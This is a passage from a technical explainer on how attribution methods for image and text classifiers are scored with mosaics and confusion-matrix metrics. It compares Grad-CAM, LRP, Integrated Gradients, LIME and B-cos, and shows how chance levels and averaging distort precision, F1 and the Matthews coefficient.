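The chance level of precision is the target region's share of the input, so precision isn't comparable between tests with different layouts. Fresz and colleagues point out that Rao and colleagues allow each class to appear only once in a grid. A two-by-two grid then has one target photograph out of four, so its chance level is 0.25. A precision of 0.40 is better than chance in this grid but worse than chance in a mosaic with two target photographs.

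To compare precision in Rao and colleagues' grid with precision in the mosaic, a tester can calculate how far a method has got from chance towards a perfect score, (precision − p) / (1 − p), where p is the precision expected by chance. A precision of 0.40 in the grid gives 0.15/0.75 = 0.20, the same as a precision of 0.60 in the mosaic. The adjustment corrects for the difference in area, but not for differences in how the testers chose their photographs.

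The problem is worse for boxes drawn around objects, because p changes from image to image. If the box around a large dog covers 70% of a photograph, a method that colours pixels at random has a precision of 0.70. In text, a 5-word target sentence beside a 20-word one would have a chance level of only 0.20. Mariotti and colleagues divide by sentence length, which brings the chance level back to 0.50.

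When p is not one half, the chance level of accuracy depends on s. With p = 1/4, it is 0.75 − 0.5s, so a method that locates the target photograph no better than chance would score 0.30 if 90% of its attribution is positive and 0.70 if 10% is. Balanced accuracy would be 0.50 in both cases, which is the main reason to prefer it in grids of this kind.

### How F1 can favour the worse map

Suppose a second method, B, explains "cat" for the same mosaic and produces 70 true positives, 26 false positives, 2 false negatives and 2 true negatives. Its positive share is 0.96, compared with 0.60 for method A.

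| Score | Method A | Chance for A | Method B | Chance for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Specificity | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

B has a higher F1 than A, although B places more of its positive attribution on the dogs and almost never marks them as evidence against "cat". B's F1 is higher because of its recall of 0.97, which is barely above chance. Powers warns about this kind of error, in which the system that is worse relative to chance gets the better score.

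F1 also leaves out the true negatives. Method A would have an F1 of 0.80 whether it had 28 units of negative attribution on the dogs or none. Fresz and colleagues noticed this in their own results and concluded that F1 mainly shows how well a method distributes its positive attribution. They recommend adding specificity or the false-positive rate if negative attribution matters.

The Matthews coefficient separates the two methods clearly. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends it for classifiers because it is high only if the classifier does well in all four cells of the confusion matrix, whereas F1 and accuracy can greatly overstate performance when the classes are unequal in size.

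However, their argument only partly applies to attribution. The tester of a classifier decides how many of the photographs show cats, whereas the total for each region in an attribution matrix depends on the method. Method B puts 72 of its 100 units on the cats, counting both signs, and 73% of its positive attribution. Its Matthews coefficient is low because 73% is barely above that overall share of 72%. For precision, the chance level is instead the half of the mosaic that the cats cover, so B's concentration on the cats counts in its favor.

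This can make the Matthews coefficient fall when a map improves. If method A put only a tenth as much attribution on the dogs, with the same ratio of positive to negative, the dogs would have 1.2 false positives and 2.8 true negatives. Precision would rise from 0.80 to 0.98, but the Matthews coefficient would drop from 0.50 to 0.29, because most of the remaining negative attribution would lie on the cats. For a model that recognises cats by features that dogs lack, the new map could well be more faithful. The Matthews coefficient is a good check on F1, but a tester should still report precision.

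For methods with no negative values, only precision is worth reporting. Their recall is always 1 and their specificity 0, so balanced accuracy is 0.50 for any map, and accuracy equals precision. The Matthews coefficient is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. F1 can still be calculated, but its chance level is 0.67, so even a random map would seem to score well.

### What determines the positive share

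Since the positive share sets the chance level of recall, specificity and F1, it matters why some methods have a high one. For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, part of the answer is arithmetic, because their attributions sum to the difference in output between input and baseline. Call this difference the net attribution, and call the sum of the absolute values, which is also the sum of the four cells, the gross attribution. If P is the positive mass and N the negative mass, the net is P − N and the gross is P + N. Adding the two gives 2P, so

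$$s = \frac{P}{P+N} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{net}}{\text{gross}}\right)$$

Method A has a net of 60 − 40 = 20 and a gross of 100, so s = (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.60. Method B has a net of 92 and the same gross, so s = 0.96.

For a given model, input and baseline, the net is the same however the method distributes the attribution, but the gross can grow without limit if positive and negative values cancel out. Suppose method A's map also contains noise that adds 225 units to each of the four cells, making them 273, 237, 237 and 253. The net is still 20, but the gross is now 1,000, and s falls from 0.60 to 0.51. Precision drops from 0.80 to 0.54 and the Matthews coefficient from 0.50 to 0.05.

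All this happens even though the cats still have a net attribution of +36 and the dogs −16, as they did before the noise. The matrix penalises the noise because it adds up the positive and negative values separately. Whether this is fair depends on how the map is used. The noise will mislead someone who looks at individual pixels, but someone who only wants to know which photograph raised the score could add up the values and get the right answer.

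Integrated Gradients shows the expected pattern on images. Fresz and colleagues describe its maps as mainly noise, with positive and negative attribution well balanced. Most of its scores were close to 0.5. The exception was precision on mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, which was higher, and they observed that the noise seemed stronger on the relevant parts of the image.

Noise of this kind is enough to produce such a result. If a map has 30 units of each sign in the target region and 20 of each sign elsewhere, its precision is 0.60, while recall, specificity and accuracy are all 0.50. The method has directed more attribution to the right photographs, but precision alone would not reveal that the sign of a value does not indicate which region it comes from.

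The model's output for the target class can also be lower for the input than for the baseline. The net is then negative and s is below one half, so the chance level is higher for specificity than for recall. LRP conserves the output score itself rather than a difference from a baseline, but the same formula applies with the total relevance as the net. If the LRP rule excludes negative values, gross and net are equal and s = 1. The formula also gives the positive share for plain gradients, but the model's output doesn't determine that share because plain gradients have no fixed sum.

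Mariotti and colleagues used the fixed sum to check their calculations. For Integrated Gradients and two related methods, they increased the number of steps or samples until the attributions summed to the required difference with an error below 1%. They stress that passing this check is necessary but doesn't guarantee a correct map. The check also doesn't determine the positive share in their matrices. Before filling the cells, they leave out the marker tokens and divide by sentence length, so the values generally no longer sum to the difference in output.

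### Averaging scores or pooling cells

A study with thousands of mosaics can calculate a score for each mosaic and average the scores, or add up each cell of the matrix over all mosaics and calculate the score once. The two results can differ enough to change which method ranks higher. Suppose a method places 90 of 100 units of positive attribution correctly in one mosaic and 2 of 10 in another. Its average precision is (0.90 + 0.20)/2 = 0.55, but its pooled precision is 92/110, or 0.84. A competing method that places 70 of 100 and 7 of 10 correctly has a precision of 0.70 either way, which is higher than the first method's average precision but lower than its pooled precision.

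Arias-Duart and colleagues average the scores of individual mosaics and report the standard deviation. This gives every mosaic the same weight, including those in which the model detected almost no evidence and the method had little to explain. Pooling the matrix cells across mosaics gives more weight to mosaics with large attribution values, which may be large only because the model's output has a larger scale there. Pooling also makes the result depend on processing that wouldn't otherwise matter. For example, dividing each map by its largest value changes how much each mosaic contributes to the pooled cells.

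Averaging can leave a score undefined when a cell total is zero. For example, if a method puts no attribution on the dogs in one mosaic, specificity for that mosaic is 0/0, and the tester has to drop the mosaic or make up a value. Pooling usually avoids this problem.

The formulas that connect the scores within one mosaic also don't hold for averages across mosaics. If one mosaic has precision 1 and recall 0.2, and another has precision 0.2 and recall 1, F1 is 0.33 in both. But average precision and average recall are both 0.60, and putting these averages into the formula gives an F1 of 0.60. For the same reason, a reader can't reconstruct the cells of the confusion matrix from a table of average scores.

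### The single bright pixel

Fresz and colleagues object that a map with one bright pixel in the right place gets a perfect score, and none of these choices resolves that objection. Such a map has one true positive and zeros in the other cells, so its precision, recall, accuracy and F1 are all 1, while its specificity, balanced accuracy and Matthews coefficient are undefined.

If a method marks a single pixel at random, its precision is 1 when the pixel lands on a target photograph and 0 when it doesn't. Each happens half of the time, so the average over many mosaics is 0.5. A method can still get high average precision by reliably finding one relevant pixel, even if it leaves out everything else the model used.

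A milder version of the problem is more likely in practice. Suppose a method assigns values of 30, 10 and 8 to three patches on the cats, and 6, 4 and 2 to three patches on the dogs. Its precision is 48/60, or 0.80. If the developer shows only values of 8 or more, precision rises to 1. The threshold has only hidden the errors on the dogs, so the map contains no more information about the model than before.

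The LIME maps in the Focus study went through a similar selection, since Arias-Duart and colleagues kept only the five most relevant patches. With so few, one misplaced patch can change the score considerably. This may partly explain why LIME's precision varied more than that of the other five methods on a dataset of museum artworks, with standard deviations between 0.25 and 0.28 for the three networks. Arias-Duart and colleagues suggest that LIME's results on this dataset may also have suffered because they didn't tune its settings.

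## Attributions that hardly depend on the class being explained

When a user switches the target class of a mosaic from "cat" to "dog", the positive attribution should move from the cats to the dogs. Class-agnostic attribution stays much the same. For example, Guided Backpropagation produced similar attributions for "tiger cat" and "boxer" in the same photograph. Arias-Duart and colleagues concluded from their mosaics that SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients are class-agnostic, whereas Grad-CAM and LRP are reliable. Other studies give reasons to doubt both conclusions.

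### The Focus benchmark

Arias-Duart and colleagues compared six methods on three image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet-18), with a version of each trained on each of four datasets. They built 200 mosaics from photographs of cats and dogs, 2,900 from museum artworks, 6,700 from MIT67 (photographs of 67 kinds of indoor scene) and 10,000 from ImageNet. LIME was too slow for the last two datasets. The table gives the mean Focus for four of the twelve combinations of classifier and dataset. Chance level is 0.50.

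| Method | Cats and dogs, VGG16 | MIT67, VGG16 | MIT67, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| LRP | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.97 | – | – | – |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Grad-CAM had the highest mean in eight of the twelve combinations, LRP in three and LIME in one. Grad-CAM's lowest mean was 0.79, for an AlexNet that classified only 36% of ImageNet photographs correctly. LRP's means ranged from 0.60 to 0.97, and Grad-CAM++'s from 0.60 to 0.76.

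Arias-Duart and colleagues call Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad "quasi random". This fits the two methods' scores on cats and dogs, which stayed between 0.49 and 0.52, but not the 0.69 that Integrated Gradients reached on MIT67 with ResNet-18. Scores there had a standard deviation of about 0.09 over 6,700 mosaics, so the mean is accurate to roughly 0.001 and can't be a chance result. It is also almost the same as the 0.70 of Grad-CAM++, which Arias-Duart and colleagues describe as well above random, and higher than LRP's 0.60 on the same dataset with VGG16. Whether a label such as "reliable" or "quasi random" fits a method therefore depends on the network.

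### Why a score of 0.5 doesn't prove that a map ignores the class

A method that gave the same map for every target class would have an average Focus of about 0.5 over a test that uses each class in turn as the target. Integrated Gradients' Focus of 0.69 on MIT67 is therefore evidence that it responds to the target class, at least with that network.

A method can have a Focus of 0.5 without being class-agnostic. For example, it could produce completely different noise for "cat" and for "dog", with half of the positive attribution on each animal both times. To find out whether a method is class-agnostic, a tester has to compare its maps for two classes on the same input.

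Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, computed two maps for each of 200 ImageNet photographs, one for the correct class and one for a randomly chosen class. They measured how alike the two maps were with an image similarity index that is 1 for identical images. The index was very close to 1 for Guided Backpropagation, Excitation Backprop and the version of LRP that passes on only positive contributions. It was between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other methods.

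Sixt and colleagues argue that Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad avoid this fault because they average ordinary gradients, though they warn that such methods may have other limitations. Their conclusions that LRP ignores the class and Integrated Gradients doesn't seem to be the opposite of Arias-Duart and colleagues'. The disagreement comes partly from what each test measures and partly from the version of LRP used.

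### Integrated Gradients on text

Integrated Gradients did much better when Mariotti and colleagues tested it on text. They used three DistilBERT classifiers, each trained on a different dataset, and scored each method by accuracy, the share of all attribution that has the correct sign for its region.

| Method | Short film reviews (1,746 mosaics) | Long film reviews (7,014 mosaics) | Tweets by emotion (1,202 mosaics) |
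|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| LIME | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Gradient, gradient × activation, DeepLIFT, Gradient SHAP | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

Mariotti and colleagues name Integrated Gradients as the best method overall, although LIME was slightly better on long reviews. Two runs of LIME on the same text often give different attributions, because it removes tokens at random and can only try a limited number of combinations.

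The four methods at chance level are harder to understand. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity for a baseline input and passes the differences back through the network. Of the methods with modified backpropagation rules that Sixt and colleagues tested on images, only DeepLIFT produced maps that clearly depended on the later layers. On text, it scored about 0.5. The networks differ, so this is only a hint that a method can respond to the class and still fail to find the right sentences.

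Gradient SHAP is the strangest case. It picks random points on the path from the baseline to the input, multiplies the gradient at each point by the difference between input and baseline, and averages the results. It also adds random noise to the input. Without that noise, it would estimate the same integral as Integrated Gradients, and the two would agree given enough samples. Yet one scored about 0.9 and the other about 0.5.

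Mariotti and colleagues don't explain the gap. One possible cause is the added noise, since a slightly altered list of numbers no longer represents any word. Another is that they used too few samples. Their check on the sum of the attributions doesn't rule out this second cause, because a noisy estimate can pass it by luck even when its individual values are far off.

### Why the same method fails on images

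Integrated Gradients does very well on text and very badly on images, and the difference in metrics can't explain this gap. Arias-Duart and colleagues measured precision, while Mariotti and colleagues measured accuracy. An accuracy of 0.92 means that only 8% of all attribution has the wrong sign for its region. If half of the attribution is positive, precision is then at least (0.50 − 0.08)/0.50 = 0.84. Precision could fall to 0.5 only if no more than 16% of the attribution were positive.

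The baseline is a more obvious possible cause. Arias-Duart and colleagues tried only a black image, whereas Mariotti and colleagues compared five special tokens: those for an unknown word, a masked word, padding, the start of a text and the separator between its parts. Integrated Gradients did quite well with all five. The unknown-word token gave the highest mean and the least variation, so Mariotti and colleagues used it for the main comparison. DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP looked random with every token. On text, then, the choice of baseline matters much less than the choice of method. This may not hold for images, because many things that a classifier should recognise are black.

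Pixels and tokens also differ in how many values each attribution combines. An image mosaic has 448 × 448 pixels, about 200,000, each with only three colour values. A text mosaic of four short sentences has about 80 tokens, and DistilBERT represents each with 768 numbers. Combining the attributions of these numbers into one value per token lets positive and negative values cancel before they enter the confusion matrix, so a token's attribution gets far more averaging than a pixel's. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mariotti and colleagues also combined the values for plain gradients, which stayed at chance level.

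Averaging neighbouring pixels can change Focus considerably. Suppose the target class is "cat", and four neighbouring pixels on a cat have attributions of +5, −4, +5 and −4, while four on a dog have +4, −5, +4 and −5. The positive attribution is 10 on the cat and 8 on the dog, so Focus is 0.56, close to chance. Averaging the pixels in pairs gives +0.5 twice on the cat and −0.5 twice on the dog, and Focus rises to 1. The original map already contained the information about the class in the balance of positive and negative values, which Focus doesn't measure because it discards the negative ones.

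Rao and colleagues tested this on real networks by blurring the finished maps, which replaced each pixel's attribution with a weighted average of the attributions around it. They used grids of four photographs from four different classes, where chance is 0.25. On VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16, blurring greatly raised the score of Integrated Gradients, and wider blurs raised it further. With the widest blur (a standard deviation of about 64 pixels on photographs 224 pixels wide), Integrated Gradients scored higher than Grad-CAM.

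This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that Integrated Gradients ignores the class. Rao and colleagues made each of the four classes the target in turn. If the map had been the same every time, the four shares of positive attribution would have added up to 1 and averaged exactly 0.25. Blurring would not have changed that average, because the four blurred maps would also have been identical. The baseline can't explain the improvement either, because blurring a finished map doesn't change the baseline.

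Rao and colleagues also checked whether blurred Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM scored well on the same grids. On VGG11, the rank correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.34 without blurring and 0.80 with a blur whose standard deviation was 32 pixels. On ResNet-18, it rose from 0.18 to 0.63. The two methods compute their maps quite differently, so the agreement suggests that both reflect the same evidence in the network.

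Unlike this blurring, SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the whole image rather than over neighbouring pixels, so a pattern of alternating signs that appears in every copy survives. Rao and colleagues applied the SmoothGrad procedure to Integrated Gradients, with 15 noisy copies per image and the best of several noise levels, and got clearly worse results than with blurring.

Blurring improved input × gradient, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, a step in ResNet-18 that centres the signals between layers around zero. Centring changes the signs of many signals, and with them the signs of the contributions. When they repeated the test on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, blurring no longer helped.

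The alternating signs are therefore the best-supported explanation for the low scores on images. Fresz and colleagues' newer study, which describes the raw maps as mainly noise, is consistent with this explanation. However, a blur wide enough to raise the scores also removes the fine detail that usually leads people to choose Integrated Gradients over Grad-CAM, and it spreads some attribution across the borders between photographs.

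### Comparing methods at the same layer

The Focus benchmark gave Grad-CAM an easier task than Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM explains only the path from the last convolutional layer to the class score, while Integrated Gradients explains the whole network. Rao and colleagues removed this advantage by running each method at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer. They computed 2,000 maps per method on VGG11 and ResNet-18.

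At the input, Integrated Gradients placed its positive attribution almost as often outside the target photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM did no better there, highlighting edges in all four photographs and getting a median score below the chance level of 0.25. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients, input × gradient and Grad-CAM found the right photograph about equally well. Most of the difference between the methods in the Focus benchmark thus comes from the layer at which people usually apply each one.

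The three methods agree on ResNet-18 partly because, with a baseline of zero, they use the same formula there, except that Grad-CAM discards negative values. The formulas match because after its last convolutional layer, the network only averages each feature map over all positions and adds up the averages with a fixed weight for each class. VGG11 has several more layers after its last convolution, so the agreement there is better evidence.

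The same arithmetic shows why a plain gradient can be useless for finding the target. When the score is an average over positions, as in ResNet-18, the gradient at the last layer is the same at every position, whether that position shows a cat, a dog or a wall. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a pattern at each position, but not whether the pattern is there. Multiplying by the activation adds this information. SmoothGrad averages plain gradients without this multiplication, which may be why it scored lower than Integrated Gradients in all twelve combinations of the Focus benchmark.

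Some differences remain at the last layer. Grad-CAM++ still placed its attribution poorly in about half of the grids, which matches its middling Focus. This is probably because it builds its weights only from positive gradients. Grad-CAM can give a negative weight to a pattern that counts against the target class, and so subtract it from the map, but Grad-CAM++ can only add patterns. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the effect on the score, also did badly. It credits pixels outside the target photograph whenever they happen to be visible together with pixels inside it.

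*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* repeated the comparison on seven convolutional networks, including much deeper ones such as ResNet-152, and tested the methods at every depth instead of three. Integrated Gradients and input × gradient improved steadily towards the last layer, while Grad-CAM was poor except near that layer.

### The second cat in the grid

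Grad-CAM did worse in DiFull, the grid in which each photograph has its own classification head and two photographs show the same class. It marked both photographs of that class, although only one could affect the score.

The error comes from averaging the gradient over the whole grid. Suppose a feature map is 1 on both cats and 0 elsewhere. Only the top left cat affects the score, so the gradient is 1 in that quarter and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.25 and multiplies the whole feature map by it, which gives both cats 0.25. Input × gradient multiplies position by position, so the top left cat gets 1 and the other gets 0. Layer-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM without the averaging, also avoids the error.

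A Focus mosaic can't reveal this fault because both cats belong to the target region, so Grad-CAM gets full credit for marking them even if the network didn't use both. It is less clear how often the fault matters in practice. It matters for networks that treat some positions differently from others, but in a network like ResNet-18, where every position affects the score in the same way, averaging the gradient loses nothing.

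Integrated Gradients and input × gradient were almost perfect in DiFull, but this result is unimpressive because a photograph with no connection to the score has a gradient of exactly zero, so these methods can't give it any attribution. Rao and colleagues point out that DiFull can't show whether the attribution inside the photograph that is connected to the score is correct.

### Which rules gave LRP its high score

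Sixt and colleagues' strongest finding applies to only some of the rules in the LRP family. They used the rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which passes on only positive contributions, to explain a VGG16 network's outputs for one photograph, first for "Persian cat" and then for "King Charles spaniel". After they scaled both maps to the same range, the absolute differences between them summed to 0.000371.

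The target class affects the calculation only by setting where the relevance starts, and repeated averaging gradually removes the starting point's effect. Suppose every layer has two neurons, A and B. Going back one layer, A passes 70% of its relevance to the A below and 30% to the B below, while B passes 40% to the A below and 60% to the B below. The A below then receives 0.70 of the relevance if it all starts in A, and 0.40 if it all starts in B. After two layers the figures are 0.61 and 0.52, and after four they are 0.575 and 0.567. The gap shrinks to 30% of its size at each step, so after ten layers the starting point hardly matters.

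Sixt and colleagues prove that long chains of this kind converge to a single pattern under fairly general conditions, as long as no layer passes on negative amounts. Negative amounts can prevent this, which is why ordinary gradients don't converge. LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 includes some negative relevance but still converged on the networks they tested. With α = 5 and β = 4, it converged less on VGG16, but the maps were noisy.

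Few people had noticed that some attributions hardly depend on the class being explained, perhaps because most ImageNet photographs contain objects of only one class. On such photographs, a map that marks every object looks correct, and if it looks wrong, people can blame the network. Mosaics avoid this problem because they contain objects of several classes.

Arias-Duart and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0 only in the convolutional layers. In the fully connected layers at the end of the network, they used the ε rule, which divides relevance in proportion to both positive and negative contributions. Sixt and colleagues tested a very similar mixture on VGG16. The relevance no longer converged in the fully connected layers, but it began to converge as soon as it reached the convolutional ones. Changing the class could therefore strengthen or weaken whole areas of the map, but it couldn't change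 which details stood out within an area.

This resolves most of the apparent contradiction. Focus measures only which photographs receive the positive attribution, so a method can score well if it gets the strength of whole areas right. LRP can therefore score 0.88 on ImageNet mosaics even if the outlines it produces within each photograph would be the same for any other class.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* arrived at a similar explanation by testing the Focus benchmark's own LRP settings, which gave high scores at every depth. It then replaced the rule in the convolutional layers with one that has an adjustable preference, γ, for positive contributions. The maps at the input were poor with γ at 0.01 or below and good with γ at 0.1 or 0.25. If the convolutional layers pass on mainly positive contributions, relevance keeps the sign it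 had at the last layer down to the pixels. The map at the input then gets its correct placement from the last layer and leaves out the negative contributions in between.

The Focus results support this account. On ResNet-18, the last layer is simple enough for the ε rule to give almost the same result as Grad-CAM. If LRP only propagates this result down to the pixels, the two methods should have nearly the same Focus, and their means indeed differ by less than 0.01 on all four datasets. On VGG16, which has three fully connected layers, the difference on MIT67 is 0.22.

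However, Sixt and colleagues report that the mixture of rules didn't prevent convergence on ResNet-50, because relevance spreads across the whole image in the late convolutional layers. But LRP's high Focus on ResNet-18 shows that it still distinguished between photographs there. ResNet-18 has fewer layers, and a mosaic is twice as wide as the photographs the network was trained on, so relevance may not spread far enough to reach the neighbouring photograph. Neither study compared the two networks with the same rules and inputs.

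LRP has another weakness that a high score can hide. Its rules depend on how a network arranges its calculations, so two networks that give the same output for every input can receive different LRP maps. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* describes how someone could rearrange a network so that pixels with no influence on the output receive high attribution.

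### Newer theory and newer models

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a newer explanation for why LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 and Guided Backpropagation produce such similar and convincing pictures. In the networks they consider, a neuron is active only if its weights point in roughly the same direction as the input. Both methods remove negative terms during the backward pass, so they mostly add up the weights of active neurons. The parts of these weights perpendicular to the input tend to cancel out, so the sum points in the direction of the input and the map looks like the photograph.

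They prove this for a network with random weights, one hidden layer and sufficiently many neurons, and use experiments to argue that it also holds for deeper, trained networks. Zheng and colleagues interpret such a map as the input information that the model uses, not as a score for each pixel. Their interpretation is more favourable than Sixt and colleagues', but under both interpretations, clear outlines are not evidence that the map explains one class rather than another.

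Almost all the results on images come from convolutional networks designed between 2012 and 2017. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* leaves vision transformers to future work. These networks divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. Some of the explanations for convolutional networks may not apply to transformers. Rao and colleagues justify blurring on the grounds that their networks are piecewise linear, so the pixels' contributions add up to the class score except for some constant terms, but transformers aren't piecewise linear.

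The results on text show that Integrated Gradients can work well on at least one transformer, DistilBERT. But DistilBERT is a small model from 2019 that only assigns labels. Mariotti and colleagues plan to extend their test to models that generate text. The target would then be a particular next word instead of one of a few classes, and a sentence from another document wouldn't necessarily be evidence against that word.

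## Attributions biased towards positive values or fixed positions

Precision uses only the positive values in an attribution map. Method A, which placed 48 of its 60 units of positive attribution on the cats, would keep its precision of 0.80 even if it lost all 40 units of negative attribution. But users would no longer see which parts of the dogs count as evidence against "cat", so they couldn't tell why the "cat" score isn't higher. In the flu example, a method without negative values could show that the sneezing and headache support the diagnosis, but not that the absence of fatigue counts against it.

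Arias-Duart and colleagues introduced the attribution confusion matrix partly to show how differently attribution methods behave. Fresz and colleagues used its four cells to compare eight methods on two ImageNet classifiers, and found two kinds of bias that precision alone doesn't reveal. Some methods produce far more positive than negative attribution, and B-cos networks favour one corner of the image regardless of what the image contains.

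### Eight methods on two networks

The two classifiers were ResNet50 and the smaller VGG11. Of the eight methods, only B-cos, Integrated Gradients, LRP and SHAP gave negative values, so the other four have only a precision score. B-cos needed its own versions of the two networks, with different parameters. For each mosaic, LIME used 1,000 altered copies and SHAP used 1,500.

They used three sets of mosaics:

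- an easy pair of classes, tabby cats and sports cars, with 100 mosaics for each target class
- a hard pair, Bernese Mountain Dogs and Greater Swiss Mountain Dogs, also with 100 mosaics for each target class
- the 10,000 ImageNet mosaics from the Focus benchmark.

They expected nearly perfect scores on the easy pair and nearly random ones on the hard pair. Precision was much lower on the hard pair than on the easy one, and ImageNet fell in between. But no method did well on every score, and results for individual mosaics varied widely, sometimes from 0 to 1.

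B-cos had high precision on all three sets but a specificity close to 0. Integrated Gradients scored close to 0.5 on the ImageNet mosaics for every metric except precision and F1, and its scores varied little between mosaics. For ImageNet, Fresz and colleagues recommend LRP and SHAP, which had the best medians overall. SHAP's specificity was more consistent than LRP's on ResNet50, while LRP did better on VGG11. But no method reached a mean specificity of 0.6 on ImageNet with ResNet50.

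The ranking by precision also changed with the network. LIME had the highest mean precision on the ImageNet mosaics with ResNet50 but ranked fifth with VGG11, where Grad-CAM was first. Fresz and colleagues don't explain LIME's drop, but it may be because LIME relies only on changes in the model's output. The target class was ResNet50's top prediction for 63% of the ImageNet mosaics, but VGG11's for only 35%. If the score for the target class is already low, hiding a patch may hardly change it, and 1,000 randomly masked copies of the image may be too few to separate a real effect from noise.

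### What a specificity near zero means

B-cos produces so little negative attribution that even placing it at random would give a specificity near 0, so the low specificity doesn't show that this attribution is misplaced.

A different score, TN / (TN + FN), measures the share of negative attribution that lies outside the target region. It is the counterpart of precision for negative attribution, and for classifiers it is called the negative predictive value. Randomly placed attribution would score one half here, the share of the mosaic outside the target region, regardless of how much of the attribution is positive. Method A scores 28/40 = 0.70, and method B, with only four units of negative attribution, scores 2/4 = 0.50. Fresz and colleagues don't include this score, so their results show that B-cos produces few negative values, but not whether those few are in the right place.

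The design of B-cos may help explain why it has so few negative attributions. With B = 2, each unit squares the cosine between its input and its weights but keeps the sign, which shrinks weak negative responses much more than strong positive ones. For example, a cosine of 0.9 becomes 0.81, while a cosine of −0.2 becomes −0.04, so the positive response goes from 4.5 times as strong as the negative one to about 20 times as strong.

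If this is the reason, the lack of negative attribution isn't an error in the map. The attributions come directly from the network's calculation, so if the network recognises cats without using any evidence against them being cats, its map should have no negative values. The other seven methods explained ordinary networks, which may work differently. Fresz and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a direct comparison with B-cos questionable.

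### Why similar classes produce more positive attribution

The excess of positive attribution was especially large on the hard pair, but such an excess can be correct. Suppose the target class is "tabby", and each of two cat photographs raises the score by 20 while each of two car photographs lowers it by 10. If a method gives each photograph a single value, it produces 40 units of positive and 20 of negative attribution, a positive share of 0.67. Now suppose the target class is "Bernese Mountain Dog", and the network can barely tell a Bernese from a Greater Swiss. If each Bernese raises the score by 20 and each Greater Swiss raises it by 15, all the attribution is positive and specificity is 0.

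The second map faithfully describes a network that treats both breeds as evidence for "Bernese". ResNet50's predictions suggest that it does something like this. Its top prediction was one of the two breeds for 91% of the dog mosaics, but "tabby" or "sports car" for only 44.5% of the cat-and-car mosaics. Fresz and colleagues suggest that the network did better on the dog mosaics because all four photographs contribute to the same classes.

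Every dog mosaic contains two photographs of each breed, and either answer counts as correct, so these percentages don't measure how well ResNet50 separates the breeds. Fresz and colleagues chose the pair because the dogs look alike to laypeople. It is reasonable to guess that ResNet50 also has trouble telling them apart, but how the dogs look to laypeople doesn't measure that.

The best mean specificity on ImageNet, less than 0.6, is hard to judge for similar reasons. A specificity of 0.58 would be well above chance for a method with a positive share of 0.60, whose chance level is 0.40, but exactly at chance for a method with a positive share of 0.42. Fresz and colleagues interpret the low figure as a sign that no method is fully satisfactory, but they don't report the positive shares needed to tell these cases apart. Even a faithful method might have low specificity on ImageNet, since mashed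 potato doesn't necessarily lower a model's score for "lorikeet".

Specificity is therefore a poor basis for ranking methods. On ImageNet with ResNet50, Integrated Gradients produces noisy maps, yet its specificity is within 0.1 of the best method's and far above that of B-cos, which is much better at placing positive attribution on the right photographs. A specificity near 0 is still a useful warning that the map gives almost no information about evidence against the class, which might matter a great deal to a user who wants to know why a classifier rejected something.

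### Why B-cos marks the upper left corner

Fresz and colleagues noticed that B-cos maps highlight the upper left corner of the image. They suspect this happens because B-cos networks have no bias terms, which are constants that an ordinary network adds to a unit's response whatever the input. A bias term can, for example, make a unit respond only to strong evidence. B-cos leaves out these constants so that the contributions of the input add up to the whole class score. Without them, the network can only get a constant from something present in every image, such as the image's edge.

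If this explanation is correct, the corner does contribute to the score, so marking it is correct. But the user learns nothing from the mark about the animal in the photograph. Fresz and colleagues support the observation with example maps. They don't measure how much attribution the corner receives or test their explanation.

The edge alone also doesn't explain why the network would rely on one corner more than the other three. The way some networks process the edge could explain it. Common versions of ResNet50 contain layers that move a window three cells wide across a map in steps of two, starting one cell outside the upper or left edge. On a row of eight cells, numbered 0 to 7, the windows cover cells −1 to 1, 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. The leftmost window includes an empty cell outside the image, but the rightmost one doesn't. Likewise, the top window includes an empty cell, but the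 bottom one doesn't. The network could easily use the empty cells at the top and left to produce a constant, but this is a guess.

A bias towards one corner affects both the mean and the spread of a method's precision. Suppose a method always puts 20 of its 100 units of positive attribution in the upper left corner and places 90% of the other 80 correctly. Precision is (72 + 20)/100 = 0.92 if a target photograph is in the upper left, and 0.72 if not. With random placement, both cases are equally likely, so the mean is 0.82, compared with 0.90 for the same method without the bias. If the tester always put a target photograph in the upper left, the bias would instead raise precision to 0.92.

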